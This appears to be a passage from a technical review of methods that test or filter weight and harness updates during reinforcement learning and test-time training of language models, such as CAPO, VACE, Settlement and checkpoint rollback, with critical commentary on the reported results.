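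The practical results are stronger. Melo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems with 5 times the learning rate and one-twelfth the batch size of a standard GRPO setup. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE collapsed to well below the original model's accuracy. CAPO's filter kept training stable while rejecting at most about 8% of tokens, and later under 2%. Adding the filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE prevented their collapse too.

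CAPO also needed a thirtieth as many responses as standard GRPO on MATH, and a ninth as many on a set of eight benchmarks. Part of this reduction comes from the aggressive settings, which made every method learn faster per response until it collapsed. The filter helped by making those settings usable.

CAPO is better understood as a guard against oversized steps than as a test of improvement. Its predictions use the same responses and rewards as the update, so an unlucky batch or a verifier error skews both.

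### Gates in language-agent training

*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a gate that covers only the harness. Each round first updates the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A separate optimiser then proposes a change to the agent's instructions and skills, based on the agent's failures. The updated model attempts the validation tasks with the old and new harness, and VACE adopts the new one only if it scores higher.

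| Method | Questions about office documents | Business workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 38.83% | 66.10% |
| Weight and harness updates, no gate | 40.67% | 68.25% |
| VACE | 45.26% | 75.19% |

The gate seems to have helped, but each score comes from one trained agent tested three times, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

Of 44 proposed harness changes, 25 raised the validation score, 17 lowered it and 2 left it the same. Qi, He and colleagues take the 17 drops as evidence that proposals need testing, but noise alone could easily produce this split. If no proposal had any real effect, about half the scores would still rise and the rest would fall. The validation sets had only 53 and 58 tasks, and one accepted change gained 3.77 points, which is two tasks out of 53. A fall of 11.31 points, or six tasks, is more likely to reflect real harm.

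VACE keeps every weight update, even if it lowers the score. On the document questions, the validation score peaked at 60.37% and ended at 47.17%. The gate never adopts a harness that scores lower than the current one, so this drop must have come from weight updates or from noise in repeated tests. For the final comparison, the researchers used the checkpoint and harness with the highest validation score.

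### Gates on the weights themselves

Some methods test new weights before keeping them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the model once, at the end of training, and return it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harmfulness is low enough. A single test avoids dividing an error budget across several tests, but a learned model scores the harmfulness, so the guarantee covers those scores and not harm itself. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small deployed models, rejects a new model if it breaks more than two previously validated behaviours. The paper says performance therefore never decreases, but two permitted losses per round could add up.

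For ordinary reinforcement learning of language models, MIPU's acceptance test comes closest to deciding whether to accept each update, but it checks for a gap between engines rather than a gain in reward. No published experiment seems to have applied a confidence bound on expected reward after each update.

The most direct evidence comes from test-time training rather than reinforcement learning. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies models that keep updating their weights on text they have just generated. The paper's gate, Settlement, makes an update permanent only if it doesn't worsen the model's predictions on a separate passage of human writing. The table gives the smallest model's loss in prediction quality at the end of a long text, compared with discarding every update from generated text. A loss of 3.01 means the typical probability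 of the correct next token is about 20 times lower.

| Rule | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| Keep every update | 3.01 |
| Make updates a quarter of the size | 0.90 |
| Reset the changed weights at regular intervals | 0.18 |
| Settlement | 0.07 |

Regular resets prevented damage nearly as well as settlement, but they kept only 44% of the benefit of learning from human text. Settlement was selective, accepting 22 of 936 updates on streams of mostly generated text and 89 of 113 on human text.

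Harmful updates are easier to detect with this gate than with one for reinforcement learning. Software can calculate both models' predictions for the same passage exactly, without sampling responses, and most of the updates refused come from a process that is clearly going wrong.

When Luo and colleagues used task reward as the test, in a simulated online shop, the gate's advantage was smaller. The model succeeded in 18.5% of tasks with the gate, 10.5% when it kept every update and 16.0% when it kept none. It succeeded in 18.0% with no gate when a frozen copy of the model generated the training text, so removing the cause of the harmful updates worked about as well as testing for them.

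### Smaller steps, larger batches or an earlier checkpoint

Smaller steps and larger batches make harmful updates rarer without identifying them. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with standard settings stayed stable without any filter, but it needed many more responses. A gate is worthwhile only if it saves more responses than its tests use. CAPO can do this because its predictions need no additional responses. If a gate samples new responses after each update, those responses would usually be more useful in a larger batch.

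This doesn't hold if the updates share a systematic error, such as a verifier mistake that the model can exploit. Smaller steps and larger batches don't remove such an error. A gate can help then, but only if its test is free of that error, as with Luo and colleagues' human-written passages.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is in effect an occasional gate on many updates at once. Under the earlier assumptions, a test after every 20 updates needs about 430 prompts, compared with 170,000 for a test of each update. Since there are also a twentieth as many tests, the total number of prompts is roughly 8,000 times lower. A few dozen prompts would be enough to detect a collapse of 10 points. However, rolling back discards the good updates in the interval along with the bad ones.

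*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes returning to an earlier checkpoint part of training. The method adds temporary extra rewards one at a time. When it removes a reward, it restores the checkpoint that scored highest on development problems while that reward was in use, along with the states of the optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Restoring the optimiser state matters because common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, which would otherwise carry the influence of the discarded updates into later ones.

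Even an occasional test can require almost no extra computation. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint using the rewards and probabilities already recorded over the preceding training steps, with an emphasis on harder questions. The model doesn't have to generate extra responses, but any mistakes in the training rewards carry over into the scores.

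A rollback also doesn't fix whatever caused the failure. If the collapse was bad luck, new batches may be enough to avoid a repeat, but if the step size or the reward caused it, the run is likely to fail again unless the developer changes it.
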